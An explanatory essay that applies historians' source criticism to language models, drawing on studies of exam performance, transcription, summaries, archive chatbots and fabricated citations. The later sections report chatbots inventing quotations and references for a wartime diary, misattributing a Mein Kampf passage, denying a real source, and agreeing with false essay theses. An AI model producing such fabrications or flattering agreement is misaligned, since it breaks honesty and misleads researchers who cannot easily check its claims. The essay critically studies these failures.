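# Can language models be trusted to reason from evidence about the past?

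## How historians test evidence and how language models answer historical questions

Source criticism is the procedure historians use to decide what a document is and what it can prove. Scholars developed it between the fifteenth century and the end of the nineteenth, and history departments still teach it. A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it, and many people now ask these programs historical questions. The answers are often correct, but a historian would still want to know what supports an answer and whether that support is sufficient.

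### From the document back to the event

History needs a special procedure because nobody can observe its subject. Langlois and Seignobos (1904), two historians at the Sorbonne, give the example of an earthquake in their manual *Introduction to the Study of History*. A person who is there when it strikes knows it directly. Anyone who comes later knows it from cracks and ruins or, once those have gone, from a witness's written account. Most historical knowledge comes from such accounts, which are only words standing for the impression an event made on the witness. Langlois and Seignobos compare the historian to a chemist who knows a series of experiments only from what his laboratory-boy tells him.

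Historians infer an event from a document by working backwards through the steps that produced the document. Someone saw or heard about the event, interpreted it and put it into words, and then other people copied the words. A mistake at any step can make the historian's conclusion wrong. Langlois and Seignobos divide the work into external and internal criticism. Historians first use external criticism to establish whether the text is still as its author left it, who the author was, and where and when he wrote. They then use internal criticism to examine what the author meant, whether he believed it, and whether he was justified in believing it.

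The German historian Ernst Bernheim, whose manual Langlois and Seignobos used, divided criticism in much the same way. In his *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie* (1903), external criticism determines whether a source may count as testimony at all, and internal criticism determines whether the events really happened. Criticism takes up 228 of the book's 741 pages and comes before the discussion of how to connect facts with one another. The division survives in Universität Rostock's *Kurzschema Quellenkritik*, a short guide for students, which lists place, date, author and addressee under external criticism, and the explanation of words and subject matter under internal criticism.

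The external questions come first because everything else depends on them. If nobody can find out anything about a document's author, place or date, Langlois and Seignobos consider it good for nothing. A signature does not settle the matter. The forger Vrain-Lucas offered the mathematician Michel Chasles signed autographs of Cleopatra, Vercingetorix and Mary Magdalene, and Chasles believed in them. To test a claimed origin, the historian looks for things the claimed author could not have written:

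- Handwriting can rule an author out. Saint Bonaventura was born in 1221, so a poem that already appears in an eleventh-century manuscript cannot be his.
- Language catches most forgers, who let slip a word or phrase from their own time.
- Official documents follow set formulas, and a royal charter without the formulas of its supposed century is spurious.
- The facts in the text help to date it. The author must have written after the latest event he knows of, and probably before the next one he would have mentioned had he known of it.

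Historians need to take the same care with copies. Suppose twenty manuscripts of a lost original survive, and eighteen have one version of a disputed passage while two have another. If scribes copied seventeen of the eighteen from the remaining one, the eighteen count as only one source for that version, so their number doesn't make it more likely to be the original. Shared mistakes are evidence of copying, because scribes working separately would be unlikely to all make the same mistakes in the same places.

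A document that passes these tests is authentic, which means only that its origin is certain. An authentic letter can still be full of lies, so Langlois and Seignobos want the historian to judge each statement in a document separately. A deed of sale contains a date, a place, a seller, a buyer, an object and a price, and any one of these may be wrong while the rest are right. Langlois and Seignobos also warn that a sincere tone and a wealth of exact detail prove nothing, though both sway most readers. A habitual liar can sound more sincere than an honest man who is unsure of his facts, and exact detail may show only that the author had a lively imagination. These warnings date from the 1890s, but they apply well to language models, which can write confident, detailed prose on any subject.

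Langlois and Seignobos compare criticism to swimming, where beginners have to suppress their instinctive movements. People instinctively accept what they read and pass it on, and even historians who agree with all the rules of criticism forget to follow them. Anyone who tests a language model should expect the same gap between knowing the rules and following them, so a model's ability to define external criticism perfectly doesn't show that it will practise it.

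### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

The best-known piece of source criticism, on the Donation of Constantine, is some four and a half centuries older than the manuals. The Donation is written as a legal document from the emperor Constantine, who ruled in the early fourth century. In it he says that Pope Sylvester baptised him and cured him of leprosy. He then gives Sylvester and all later popes the Lateran palace, the imperial crown and robes, authority over the other great bishoprics, and Rome, Italy and the western provinces, and announces that he will withdraw to Byzantium. Hardly anyone doubted the document between the ninth and fifteenth centuries, and at least ten popes cited it.

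Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, attacked the Donation of Constantine in 1440. He had a political interest in doing so, because he was secretary to Alfonso, king of Aragon, Sicily and Naples, who was contesting Italian territory with the pope. Nicholas of Cusa had made some of the same points about seven years earlier, but *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (English translation by Christopher Coleman, 1922) made the fuller case and convinced the wider world.

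His best argument is that the Donation refers to Constantinople before the city existed. It places the pope above four patriarchal sees, the seats of the most senior bishops: Alexandria, Antioch, Jerusalem and Constantinople. But its text dates it to the first days after the emperor's baptism, when Constantinople was still a town called Byzantium. The forger also contradicts himself, because a page later Constantine declares that he means to build a city there and give it his name.

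Other errors support the same conclusion. Constantine issues his decree together with his "satraps", a Persian title for governors, but Valla had never come across a Roman satrap in any council or province. The emperor hands over a diadem of pure gold and gems, but Valla held that a diadem was a band of cloth. The list of lands includes Judea, a name he thought had died out after the destruction of Jerusalem. The Latin is full of usages that no secretary of Constantine's would have accepted.

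These anachronisms prove that the author lived long after Constantine, but they don't establish a date. Valla did not work one out, but later scholars did, using the same kind of evidence. Coleman notes that "satrap" came into use for high officials at Rome only in the middle of the eighth century. By then the word *seu*, which means "or" in classical Latin, often meant "and". Valla mocked the odd *seu* as bad Latin without seeing that it was a clue to the date. Other phrases match the style of Paul I, pope from 757 to 767, and Coleman gives the papal chancery in those years as the most probable origin.

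Somebody might forge a deed for a real gift, so the anachronisms also do not prove that Constantine gave nothing away. To show that, Valla needed evidence from outside the document. Eutropius, a historian old enough to have seen Constantine, wrote about the emperors who followed and never mentions any transfer of the West to the pope. Valla owned many gold coins of Constantine and his successors, but nobody had ever seen a coin that a pope had issued as ruler of Rome in those years.

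Valla also checked the source given for the Donation. The collection of church law where he read it cites the *Acts of Sylvester*, a life of the pope that churches read aloud on the saint's day. Valla knew the book, and the grant was not in it. Copies were easy to find, yet the false citation had stood for centuries.

(Coleman counts Valla's study of words as internal criticism. By the manuals' definition it is external, because the question was who wrote the document and when, even though the clues lay inside the text.)

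Valla made mistakes that the manuals would have warned him about. He mocked the forger for calling the people subject to the Roman *church*, but he was working from a defective copy, and better manuscripts say they were subject to Roman rule. Worse, to show what Constantine had really given, he quoted a letter attributed to Pope Melchiades, Sylvester's predecessor, which Coleman calls "as palpable a forgery as the Donation". Valla did not examine this letter, which helped his case, as carefully as he examined the document he wanted to discredit.

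### Evidence that nobody meant to leave

The Donation is very good evidence about the eighth-century papacy, though it is worthless as evidence about Constantine. The popes were then breaking away from the emperor at Constantinople, and the forger unintentionally left evidence that somebody wanted written authority for powers the popes had already gained.

The French medievalist Marc Bloch, whose book *The Historian's Craft* was published after his death, thought that reading sources for what they reveal unintentionally was the most remarkable achievement of modern historical research. In *Unintentional Revelations*, a lecture on the history of the idea, Ginzburg (2016) quotes him on the "larger and larger role attributed to unintentional evidence". Bloch meant not only records such as old bills and tax rolls but also chronicles and memoirs, which people write deliberately to tell a story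 and which historians had learned to read against their writers' intentions.

The British historian Arthur Marwick, quoted in *Marwick on Witting and Unwitting Testimony*, distinguished between witting and unwitting testimony. Witting testimony is what the author of a document meant to convey, and unwitting testimony is what the author revealed without knowing it, often because everybody at the time took it for granted. A merchant's letter complaining about a late delivery is witting testimony about the delivery and unwitting testimony about how long he thought a delivery should take. A model can summarise such a letter well by following what the merchant meant to say. To find the unwitting testimony, it has to use the letter to answer a question the merchant never had in mind.

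### Historians and students with the same documents

Manuals prescribe how historians should work, but Sam Wineburg, an American educational psychologist, wanted to see what they actually do. For *Historical Problem Solving* (1991), he gave eight historians and eight high school seniors the same written documents and pictures about the Battle of Lexington, the skirmish that opened the American War of Independence in 1775. He asked them to think aloud as they studied the material, and compared how the two groups worked.

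He identified three habits from the comparison. Sourcing means looking at who wrote a document, when and why, before reading it. Corroboration means checking documents against one another before accepting an important detail. Agreement between two documents supports a claim only if the second author did not get it from the first. Contextualisation means placing a document and the events it describes in their time and setting. The historians also doubted their own readings and qualified their conclusions, while the students settled on an interpretation quickly and seldom went back to it.

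Wineburg explains in a companion article that six of the eight historians had doctorates and two were working towards one. Only four considered themselves specialists in American history, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to knowledge of the Revolution. Sixteen people is a small sample, though, and the historians had all trained at four leading American universities. Cowgill and Waring (2017), in *Historical Thinking*, later repeated part of the study with teachers and students, and Wineburg's three terms are now common in research on history teaching.

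Sourcing requires access to the document, with the author's name and the date on it. Whether a language model has that access depends on how it produced its answer.

### Three ways a model can answer

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. They then train it further to answer questions. Anything the collection contained about Valla or Lexington influences, through the weights, which words the model produces. Models can recite some widely copied passages word for word, but the weights contain no record linking each fact to the books it came from.

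A model can answer a historical question from its weights alone or from documents the user provides, such as pasted text or an attached scan. It can also use retrieval, searching for documents and reading them before it answers.

People easily confuse testing what a model remembers from training with testing how it handles documents it is given. *The leading AI models are now very good historians* (Willison, 2025), a programmer's comment on some tests by the historian Benjamin Breen, soon needed an update because critics had assumed that Breen was testing what models remembered. Breen had supplied original documents every time. Willison rightly accepted that even the best models of the day recalled historical facts imperfectly from their training, but recall was not what Breen was testing.

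King Alfonso employed Lorenzo Valla when Valla wrote against the Donation, as page 4 of Coleman's introduction confirms. Suppose a model is asked who employed Valla at the time, and it answers "King Alfonso" and cites that page. All three set-ups could produce exactly the same answer and citation, but the citation would mean something different in each.

If the model answered from its weights, it had no copy of Coleman to consult and produced the reference as it produced the king's name, as a likely sequence of words. The reference may well be right, since the book is famous and free to read online, but it is not a record of anyone or anything consulting page 4. It is a guess, perhaps an excellent one, that the page exists and contains the statement, and the same process can produce a reference to a page that does not exist.

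If the user pasted in Coleman's introduction, the reference points to a passage in the model's input, and the user can check it in seconds. The answer may still not have come from that passage. The model may have drawn the king's name from its weights and added the page number afterwards, or it may have misread the page. Such errors are easy to find. External criticism is left to the user, who chose the document. A model given the copy that Valla used will work from the same corrupt text as he did.

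When a model uses retrieval, its reference points to something the system fetched, and a log of its searches can record what that was. But software has chosen the source, which may be Coleman's book, an encyclopedia article that paraphrases Coleman, or a page that another model wrote. The system may also have cited the whole book after seeing only the few lines that a search engine displays. Someone still has to ask where the document comes from, and it is not clear that anyone has.

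So the model has the source available when it answers only if documents are supplied or retrieved. Only then can a reference work like a historian's footnote, which directs readers to what the author consulted. In practice, one sentence of an answer may rest on a retrieved page and the next on the model's weights, with nothing in the prose to mark the change. The old advice to judge a document statement by statement therefore applies to these answers too.

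Whichever way a model answers, a historian would ask it five questions about its evidence, and the Donation illustrates each one. The first is what kind of source the model is using. A model should recognise that the Donation is useless as evidence for the reign of Constantine but is first-hand evidence for the papacy four centuries later. The second is where the source comes from, which includes the forger's time and place and which of the surviving copies the model has read. The third is whether the source supports the claim, and Valla had to know what was in the *Acts of Sylvester* to find that it did not. The fourth is whether the source is independent. Ten popes cited the Donation, but their citations add no evidence beyond the one document they all relied on. The fifth is how sure we can be. Coleman had no doubt that the Donation was a forgery, but he wrote only "most probable" about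 which pope it was forged under.

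## Primary and secondary sources

A primary source is a document or object that historians use as evidence because it comes from the events under study or from people close to them. A secondary source is a later account whose author drew on other sources to describe or explain the past. The same document can be either, depending on the question being studied. Coleman's 1922 edition of Valla is a secondary source on the Donation of Constantine, but a primary source on how scholars of the 1920s wrote about the papacy.

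Whether a document is a primary or secondary source depends on what the historian wants to find out. Four awkward cases illustrate this.

A school textbook printed in Warsaw in 1952 is a secondary source on eighteenth-century Poland, and probably a poor one. It is a primary source for a historian of Stalinist schooling, for whom its distortions are the most useful part.

A soldier who fought in a battle writes his memoirs forty years later. Historians normally class the memoir as primary because he was there. But in those forty years he has read regimental histories and told the story many times. Some of his sentences may rest on what he read, and for those he is a secondary source, even when he writes "I". Each statement therefore has to be classed as primary or secondary separately, as Langlois and Seignobos advised for judging reliability.

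When a London newspaper reprints a Paris newspaper's report of a riot, the reprint adds no new evidence about the riot, so a historian of the riot should look for the Paris issue. But a historian who wants to know what Londoners had heard by the day the reprint appeared needs the London paper.

The last case is a modern transcription of a manuscript. Historians usually cite it as if it were the manuscript, which does no harm if they want to know what a merchant ordered. But the editor had to decipher the handwriting, expand the abbreviations and perhaps modernise the spelling. For a study of the merchant's spelling, a modernised transcription is mostly evidence about the editor.

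A model could label all four correctly and still use them badly. It also has to interpret a source in light of who produced it and when, a habit Wineburg called sourcing. It must also distinguish the original from its own version. When a model transcribes, translates or summarises a document, it produces a new text, and readers need to know which of the two they are reading. A model that does one of these tasks well may still do the others badly.

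### Eight models and a Polish school exam

The *Matura* is the exam that Polish pupils take at the end of high school. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave the history exams from 2023, 2024 and 2025 to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The exams contain nine essay topics and 112 short questions, nearly all about a text, picture, map or table printed alongside. Each model answered every question three times, in Polish and without worked examples. The team marked the answers using the official scheme, and an experienced *Matura* examiner checked the marks.

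Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest with 96.6%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1% over the three years. Even the lowest result, GPT-4o's on the 2025 paper, would have put a pupil at the 94th centile. Six of the models scored between 2.3 and 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history, but the top two scored nearly the same on both.

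These scores are very weak evidence of whether models can label sources, because the examiners have already labelled them. *Egzamin maturalny Formuła 2023 Historia* (2024), set by Poland's Central Examination Board (CKE), prints its extracts under headings such as "Fragment of a historical study" or "Fragments of a medieval chronicle".

Question 2 gives a "fragment of a speech by an ancient ruler", a heading that would not satisfy a strict historian. In it, Alexander the Great lists his conquests for his soldiers, but the words come from Arrian, who wrote more than four centuries after Alexander died. Historians value Arrian highly because he used eyewitness accounts that are now lost, but ancient historians also composed speeches for their characters. Candidates have to decide whether a map shows the political situation at the time of the speech. The sample answer in the board's marking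 key, *Zasady oceniania rozwiązań zadań* (2024), dates the speech from its contents and assumes that Alexander delivered it. A candidate who does the same gets the mark. That is reasonable in a school exam, but it means a candidate can score highly without ever asking where a text came from.

### What went wrong on question 7

Trzoss and colleagues examined answers that scored zero and found two recurring faults. The first, which they call temporal disorientation, is placing the right people or ideas in the wrong period or order. The second, source decontextualisation, is treating what a document says as information about the world without asking who wrote it, when and why. Their main example is question 7 of the 2024 paper, which was the hardest for the models, with a mean score of 0.25 out of 1.

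The question consists of two passages from the *Polish Chronicle* by an anonymous author known as Gallus. The examiners removed the names of the Polish rulers.

- In fragment A, Henry V is about to invade Poland. He demands that its ruler take back his brother and pay 300 marks a year in tribute, or else supply 300 knights. The ruler refuses.
- In fragment B, the chronicler explains how a king came to be driven out of Poland. The king had punished a bishop for treason by having his limbs cut off, and the chronicler defends neither man.

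Candidates must decide which fragment describes the later events and justify the choice using both fragments. According to the marking key, they do this by identifying the events. Henry V and the quarrel between brothers point to Bolesław the Wrymouth, whose brother Zbigniew had German support in the early twelfth century. The expelled king and the mutilated bishop are Bolesław the Bold and Stanisław of Szczepanów, from several decades earlier, so the answer is A. Candidates who choose correctly but give a wrong or incomplete justification earn no marks.

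Six of the eight models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored zero in all three runs. According to Trzoss and colleagues, the six worked out the order by comparing the content of the passages when they should have considered the authorial context.

That diagnosis doesn't fit the question very well. Both passages come from the same book by the same author, so knowing who wrote them and when cannot show which events came first. Candidates have to date the events described, not the texts, and the marking key does this entirely from content. The six models must have made a different mistake, perhaps comparing the passages as stories without placing either one in a particular reign. That would still be a failure of historical reasoning, but it is closer to temporal disorientation than to source decontextualisation.

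Pupils found the question hard too. In *Sprawozdanie za rok 2024*, the board's report on the exam, Kowalczyk, Palkij and Suski (2024) put the pupils' success rate at 22%, slightly below the models' 25%. Many candidates chose the wrong fragment. One described both events correctly but still chose wrongly, most likely because they did not know the order of the kings. Others chose the right fragment but confused Zbigniew with a later exile, Władysław.

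The examiners could have used the same two passages to test source decontextualisation, but they did not. The chronicler wrote in the 1110s at the court of Bolesław the Wrymouth, the ruler who defies Henry V in fragment A, and the defiant reply is just what a court author would want his patron to have said. The king in fragment B was that patron's uncle, which may be why the chronicler is so careful about him. The chronicler was also writing soon after the invasion but a generation after the bishop's death. A model decontextualises the source if it reports that "Bolesław replied that he would not submit to force" without attributing the reply to a chronicler at Bolesław's court.

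Question 11.2 of the following year's paper comes nearer, because it is about when documents were written. CKE's *Egzamin maturalny Formuła 2023 Historia* (2025) prints extracts from three constitutions and has candidates decide which is the oldest. One sets up a Congress with a Senate and a House of Representatives, one gives executive power to a Directory of five, and one declares the king's person sacred. They are the American constitution of 1787, the French one of 1795 and the Polish one of 1791. Trzoss and colleagues report that models recognised the documents but failed to put them in order. The marks on the two questions are all or nothing to a surprising degree:

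| Model | Which events are later? (2024) | Which document is oldest? (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Grok 4 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on the exam overall, got neither question right in any run. The dates of these constitutions are in standard reference books, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the errors. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that on the hardest questions the models lack the ability to reason within a period, and the constitutions support that conclusion better than the chronicle does.

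### Essays that argue the wrong side

For the essay, candidates take a position on a thesis and defend it. One topic in 2024 was the claim that wars with Turkey contributed more than any other conflict to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. Trzoss and colleagues judged some theses to be false or only partly true, and checked whether the models argued against them. GPT-5.4 agreed outright with 66.7% of the theses it should have disputed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, disputing 77.8%.

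Essays on the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 for essays on the right side. Trzoss and colleagues infer that the exam rewards fluent writing over historical thinking.

The examiners would partly disagree, because their marking scheme deliberately ignores which side an essay takes. Kowalczyk and colleagues explain that candidates could take any position on the thesis, and that the best marks went to those who supported theirs with plenty of well-chosen facts. A pupil who makes a good case for a doubtful thesis has still shown some skill. But we can't tell from a near-perfect essay mark whether a model weighed the evidence before it chose a side, and a tendency to agree is a serious fault in a model that people ask leading questions. The percentages are all multiples of one ninth, so each model was probably judged on only nine such essays, and the ranking of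 individual models may not mean much.

The study has other limits, most of which Trzoss and colleagues acknowledge. It used only three exam papers, which are online with their answers, so the models may have been trained on them. However, the models did worst on culturally specific Polish questions, where memorised answers would have helped most. The examination board publishes only aggregate results for humans. Pupils choose one essay topic while the models wrote on all three, so the comparison relies on rescaled scores. The team used one plain prompt throughout, and telling the models to consider author and date might well have changed the results on the harder questions.

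### When the model's version replaces the source

A transcription should reproduce its source without additions or omissions. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Maria Levchenko of the University of Bologna tested whether models can do this. She gave eleven image-reading models 1,030 scanned pages from 428 Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. She chose pages with no online transcription, so the models could not have memorised them, and compared the results with hand-corrected transcriptions that kept the original spelling.

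The models did well on the usual measure, the share of characters they got wrong. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 3.36% wrong, compared with 21.55% to 45.96% for three existing text-recognition systems. But Gemini's error rate on letters specific to the period was 9.83%, about three times as high, and the mistakes had a pattern.

The models mostly modernised the spelling. The Bolsheviks reformed Russian spelling in 1918, abolishing several letters and dropping the hard sign that used to end many words. When models transcribed books printed more than a century before the reform, they often applied it anyway, changing дѣло ("matter") to дело. The worst case was the letter ї, which printers were gradually replacing with і during the eighteenth century. Models kept it between 2.1% and 30.3% of the time. In Levchenko's books from the 1750s to the 1770s, the letter appears about eight times per document.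 A historian who used the models' transcriptions to study its decline would wrongly conclude that it was already rare in those decades.

Some models also made the opposite mistake, inserting letters that Peter the Great had removed from secular printing around 1708. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about once per document, while Claude 3.7 never did. When Levchenko's prompt described the period in Russian, the models kept significantly more of the genuine old letters. False letters fell from 0.23 to 0.13 per document, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

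Historians date texts by such details. Someone who applied Valla's method to one of these transcriptions might find a medieval letter in a book from 1780 and suspect the printer or the author, when the model had put it there.

Levchenko attributes the modernising to the training data, because editors and digital collections have long printed the Russian classics in modern spelling. Her results don't establish her further claim that models cannot learn which period a spelling belongs to unless their training texts carry dates. She acknowledges that she had no access to the commercial models' training data or inner workings. A small specialised model that she trained on 575 corrected pages had an error rate of only 1.83%, so software can copy these books faithfully with suitable training. Her figures also cover only one script, half a century of printing and the models of 2025.

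Summaries replace the source more openly. Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell University, had ChatGPT summarise testimonies that Holocaust survivors recorded in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut in 1995. Scimex's *AI risks overwriting history* (2025), a press release about his article, reports that ChatGPT left out part of one survivor's testimony. Luisa D., who was seven at the time, remembered her mother cutting her own finger to give a dying child drops of blood, "the faintest trace of moisture". Burzlaff concludes that such systems smooth over suffering and contradiction, and that if they fail with the Holocaust, they will distort subtler histories too.

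One omission can't carry that much. Every summary leaves most things out, and the press release mentions no summaries by human readers to set beside ChatGPT's. Burzlaff himself grants that AI can point out angles historians have not considered. His example does show what is at risk, though. A summariser keeps what seems typical, such as hunger, flight and loss, and a historian often wants the one detail that nobody else could have supplied. The testimony is a primary source, with the complications of any account given fifty years afterwards. The summary is a secondary source with ChatGPT as its author, and it becomes dangerous when somebody quotes it as Luisa D.'s account. (A model may also put words in a witness's mouth that appear in no testimony at all.)

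### Chatbots in the archive

Some archives now offer readers a chatbot. The European Parliament's, called Archibot, runs on Anthropic's Claude, and the National Library of Luxembourg has one too. Both search an index of digitised documents and return a short answer with references. In a forthcoming article on these tools, *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, the historian Finola Finn and the philosopher Donal Khosrowi argue that finding documents and working out what they show about the past are different services, which archives and developers present as one.

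The confusion between sources and accounts of them began with Archibot's page, which invited users to type a search and, immediately afterwards, to enter a question. One suggested question was "What was the Maastricht Treaty?", a request for a historical account rather than a file. The Parliament's archive announced that its holdings "now speak directly to citizens". One delighted reader commented on the LinkedIn launch announcement that history was at last available without filters, opinions or intermediaries.

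A chatbot adds intermediaries between the reader and the sources. Officials decided what to write down, archivists decided what to keep, and other people decided what to digitise. Scanning can lose a change of ink or handwriting, and text recognition introduces errors. Then the retrieval system selects a few documents and the model interprets them. According to figures cited by Finn and Khosrowi, Archibot uses at most ten documents per answer, drawn from 75,000 checked files, out of 1.5 million in the archive. A historian who relied on ten documents would have to explain why she chose them, but the chatbot's user gets a fluent answer without that explanation and may get a different one by rephrasing the question.

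Finn and Khosrowi consider the objection that people misunderstood archives and wrote bad history long before chatbots. They reply that chatbots make the problem worse, because people may now rely on a system that is more error-prone and harder to question than a human expert. That is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They quote social media comments and marketing copy, and don't measure how often the chatbots are wrong or how many users are misled. They also acknowledge that the chatbots sometimes warn of bias in the documents and state that their answers are based only on those documents.

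Their remedies are modest and easy to adopt. They want archives to state what each tool is for and how many documents it covers, and perhaps to call its output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer.

These tools can also help researchers find sources that older catalogues would miss. Finn and Khosrowi point out that a natural-language search can bring together documents on a common theme that share no keyword or catalogue tag. Suppose a researcher wants to know what members of the European Parliament said about acid rain. A keyword search will miss a debate in which every speaker talked about "transboundary air pollution", but a system that matches meanings can find it. If the chatbot has misdescribed the debate, she will notice when she reads the original transcript. But the transcript won't show her which other debates the system failed to return, so she still needs the catalogue.

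## Invented sources

The archive chatbots at least draw their references from an index of real files. A general chatbot that answers from its weights has no such index and can cite a letter, an article or an entire archive that never existed. Historians catch bad references by asking about provenance, meaning where a document or claim comes from and who has passed it on.

Historians can trace the provenance of a schoolgirl's diary from wartime Japan almost step by step. In 1944 Setsuko S. was a 16-year-old evacuee in rural Shizuoka, where she went to school and worked in an aeroplane factory. She wrote the diary as homework. Her family had it privately printed in 2019, and Jordan Sand, a professor of Japanese history at Georgetown University, translated one paragraph for his students.

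Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, traces the news in that paragraph to an American magazine. Setsuko was writing about Saipan, a Pacific island that American troops had captured more than a month earlier. Japan no longer had direct communication with the island. Robert Sherrod of *Time* reported that Japanese civilians had killed themselves there at the end of the battle. Japanese newspapers exaggerated his story, and Setsuko, who read it in one of them, dramatised it further. Her diary is good evidence of what a girl on the home front read and thought she ought to feel, but poor evidence of what happened on Saipan.

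### Inventions, forgeries and mistakes

An invented source is a reference, quotation or archival record that a model produces although nothing corresponds to it. People had trouble with bad references long before chatbots, and the older kinds need different remedies:

- A forgery is a real object that somebody made in order to deceive. Valla could study the Latin of the Donation of Constantine because the document existed. An invented source usually consists of a reference and nothing else, so there is no handwriting to examine. Nor does a model need any intention to deceive in order to produce one.
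- A garbled reference points to a real work but gets some of the details wrong. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, a study of false references in computer science, give the example of a paper cited as "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". Two databases had no such title. A long search by hand turned up the real paper, by the same authors at the same conference, under a much longer name.
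- An honest mistake is a slip or misjudgement by someone who did consult a source. Valla made one when he quoted the forged letter of Pope Melchiades as genuine.

It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Sixteen papers at leading AI conferences cite a well-known paper called "AugMix" under the same slightly wrong title, most likely because authors copied the reference from one another. Xu and colleagues also found a 2022 paper that cites an article called "Heimdallr" in the proceedings of a 2021 conference. They searched the complete proceedings and didn't find it, but the citing paper came out before ChatGPT, so a chatbot probably didn't invent the reference. A missing work therefore doesn't prove that a model invented it, and somebody has to find out where the reference came from.

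### A diary that three chatbots had never seen

At the end of the spring 2026 semester, Sand noticed a puzzling misquotation in a student's paper and wondered whether a chatbot had access to his translation, which is not online. He asked Gemini Pro, ChatGPT and DeepSeek what Setsuko S. had written about Saipan in her diary.

Gemini Pro's answer described Setsuko as a typist for a company on the island. It said her diary began with the words "Now begins our cave life" and moved from "pride and duty" to "profound disillusionment" as American ships filled the horizon. ChatGPT's answer included several lines of direct quotation, all false. DeepSeek's answer correctly reported no "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" on the diary. When Sand asked Gemini Pro and ChatGPT for their sources, both produced further inventions.

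Sand's question gave a woman's name and mentioned a diary and an island. It didn't mention the battle or say that Setsuko had ever been to Saipan. She could have lived there in the quieter years of Japanese rule, or gone there on honeymoon after the war. Sand argues that the chatbots put her in the battle because the great majority of English-language references connecting Japan with Saipan are about the battle. The line about cave life comes from the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier, which popular accounts online often quote. Sand calls this the lowest common denominator problem, in which chatbots rely on the most popular sources and less common voices disappear.

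Setsuko ended the real entry by hoping to be no weaker than the women who had died on Saipan, which is the opposite of the sentiment in Gemini's version. A historian who believed Gemini would have taken her for a disillusioned eyewitness, when she was a patriotic schoolgirl who was never on Saipan. Gemini also called the diary "one of the most powerful civilian testimonies" and ChatGPT called it "one of the most frequently cited", though hardly anyone outside Setsuko's family and Sand's classroom could have read it.

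The test was small, with three chatbots and one question, and Sand is careful not to conclude much from DeepSeek's good answer. He is less careful when he suggests that invention is fundamental to the design of generative AI, since DeepSeek is generative AI too. His point about popular sources has some support elsewhere. The Lucy Family Institute at Notre Dame publicised work by a research team that tried more than 3,500 prompts about four modern conflicts, in seven languages, and found both fabricated content and a bias towards whatever was most common in the data.

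Models can also invent an origin for a real text. In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, describes asking Gemini to analyse a passage from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Gemini attributed the passage to *The Future of War* by the British military writer Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and built a plausible interpretation on that basis. Every word of the passage was genuine, so searching for the text would have exposed the error at once, more quickly than searching for the supposed author.

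ChatGPT also told Waddington that a real source didn't exist. It had first pointed her to a mention of the antisemitic children's book *Der Giftpilz* in Goebbels' diary, and she checked that the entry was real. In a later session, it told her that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. Someone who had asked only the second time would have missed a genuine source. Waddington observes that only people who already know the material can see these failures.

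### How a model comes to invent a reference

A model learns what references look like from the many examples in scholarly writing, most of which follow a few patterns of surname, year, title, journal, volume and page numbers. But a particular article may appear only twice in its training data, and a particular letter in an archive may not appear at all.

Suppose someone asks a language model for a source on grain prices in a small Baltic port in the 1690s. The model writes its answer piece by piece, each time choosing something likely to follow what it has already written. It begins with a surname common among economic historians of the region, then adds a title made from words that go with grain and ports, a journal that prints such articles, and a volume number that suits the year. Each choice is reasonable, but no step checks whether the finished reference exists. The most likely pieces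 are also the true ones for a famous work, because they appear together so often in the model's training data, but they are only plausible for an obscure one. The result may look like a reference that Xu and colleagues found in a 2025 paper. It credits Alex Brown and James Wilson with a nonexistent article, "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", supposedly published in the *Journal of Software Engineering* in 2023.

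Several experiments fit this account. Xu and colleagues repeatedly asked 13 models for references in computer science. The real papers that kept coming back were famous ones, while the invented references changed more from run to run. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for either "seminal and foundational" or "recent and influential" works. The models invented 55.0% of the foundational references and 74.1% of the recent ones, and all ten did worse on recent work. Both figures are well above the study's overall average, so they presumably cover only some of the prompts. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, but some may also have come out after the models' training ended, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

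References to real papers also contain mistakes. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found that among references that led to a real paper, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors in only 51.7%. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the others. Models may get the first author right more often because reference lists often shorten a long list of authors to the first one and "et al.", although Topaz and colleagues didn't test that.

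This doesn't explain why a model answers instead of declining. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, examined that choice in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declined questions about people. A pattern of internal activity that leads to "I can't answer" was on from the start, and patterns that respond to familiar names switched it off. The model declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers. When asked for one by the much better-known Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model didn't know enough about him to answer correctly. When the researchers switched off the default artificially, the model said that a made-up person called Michael Batkin played chess.

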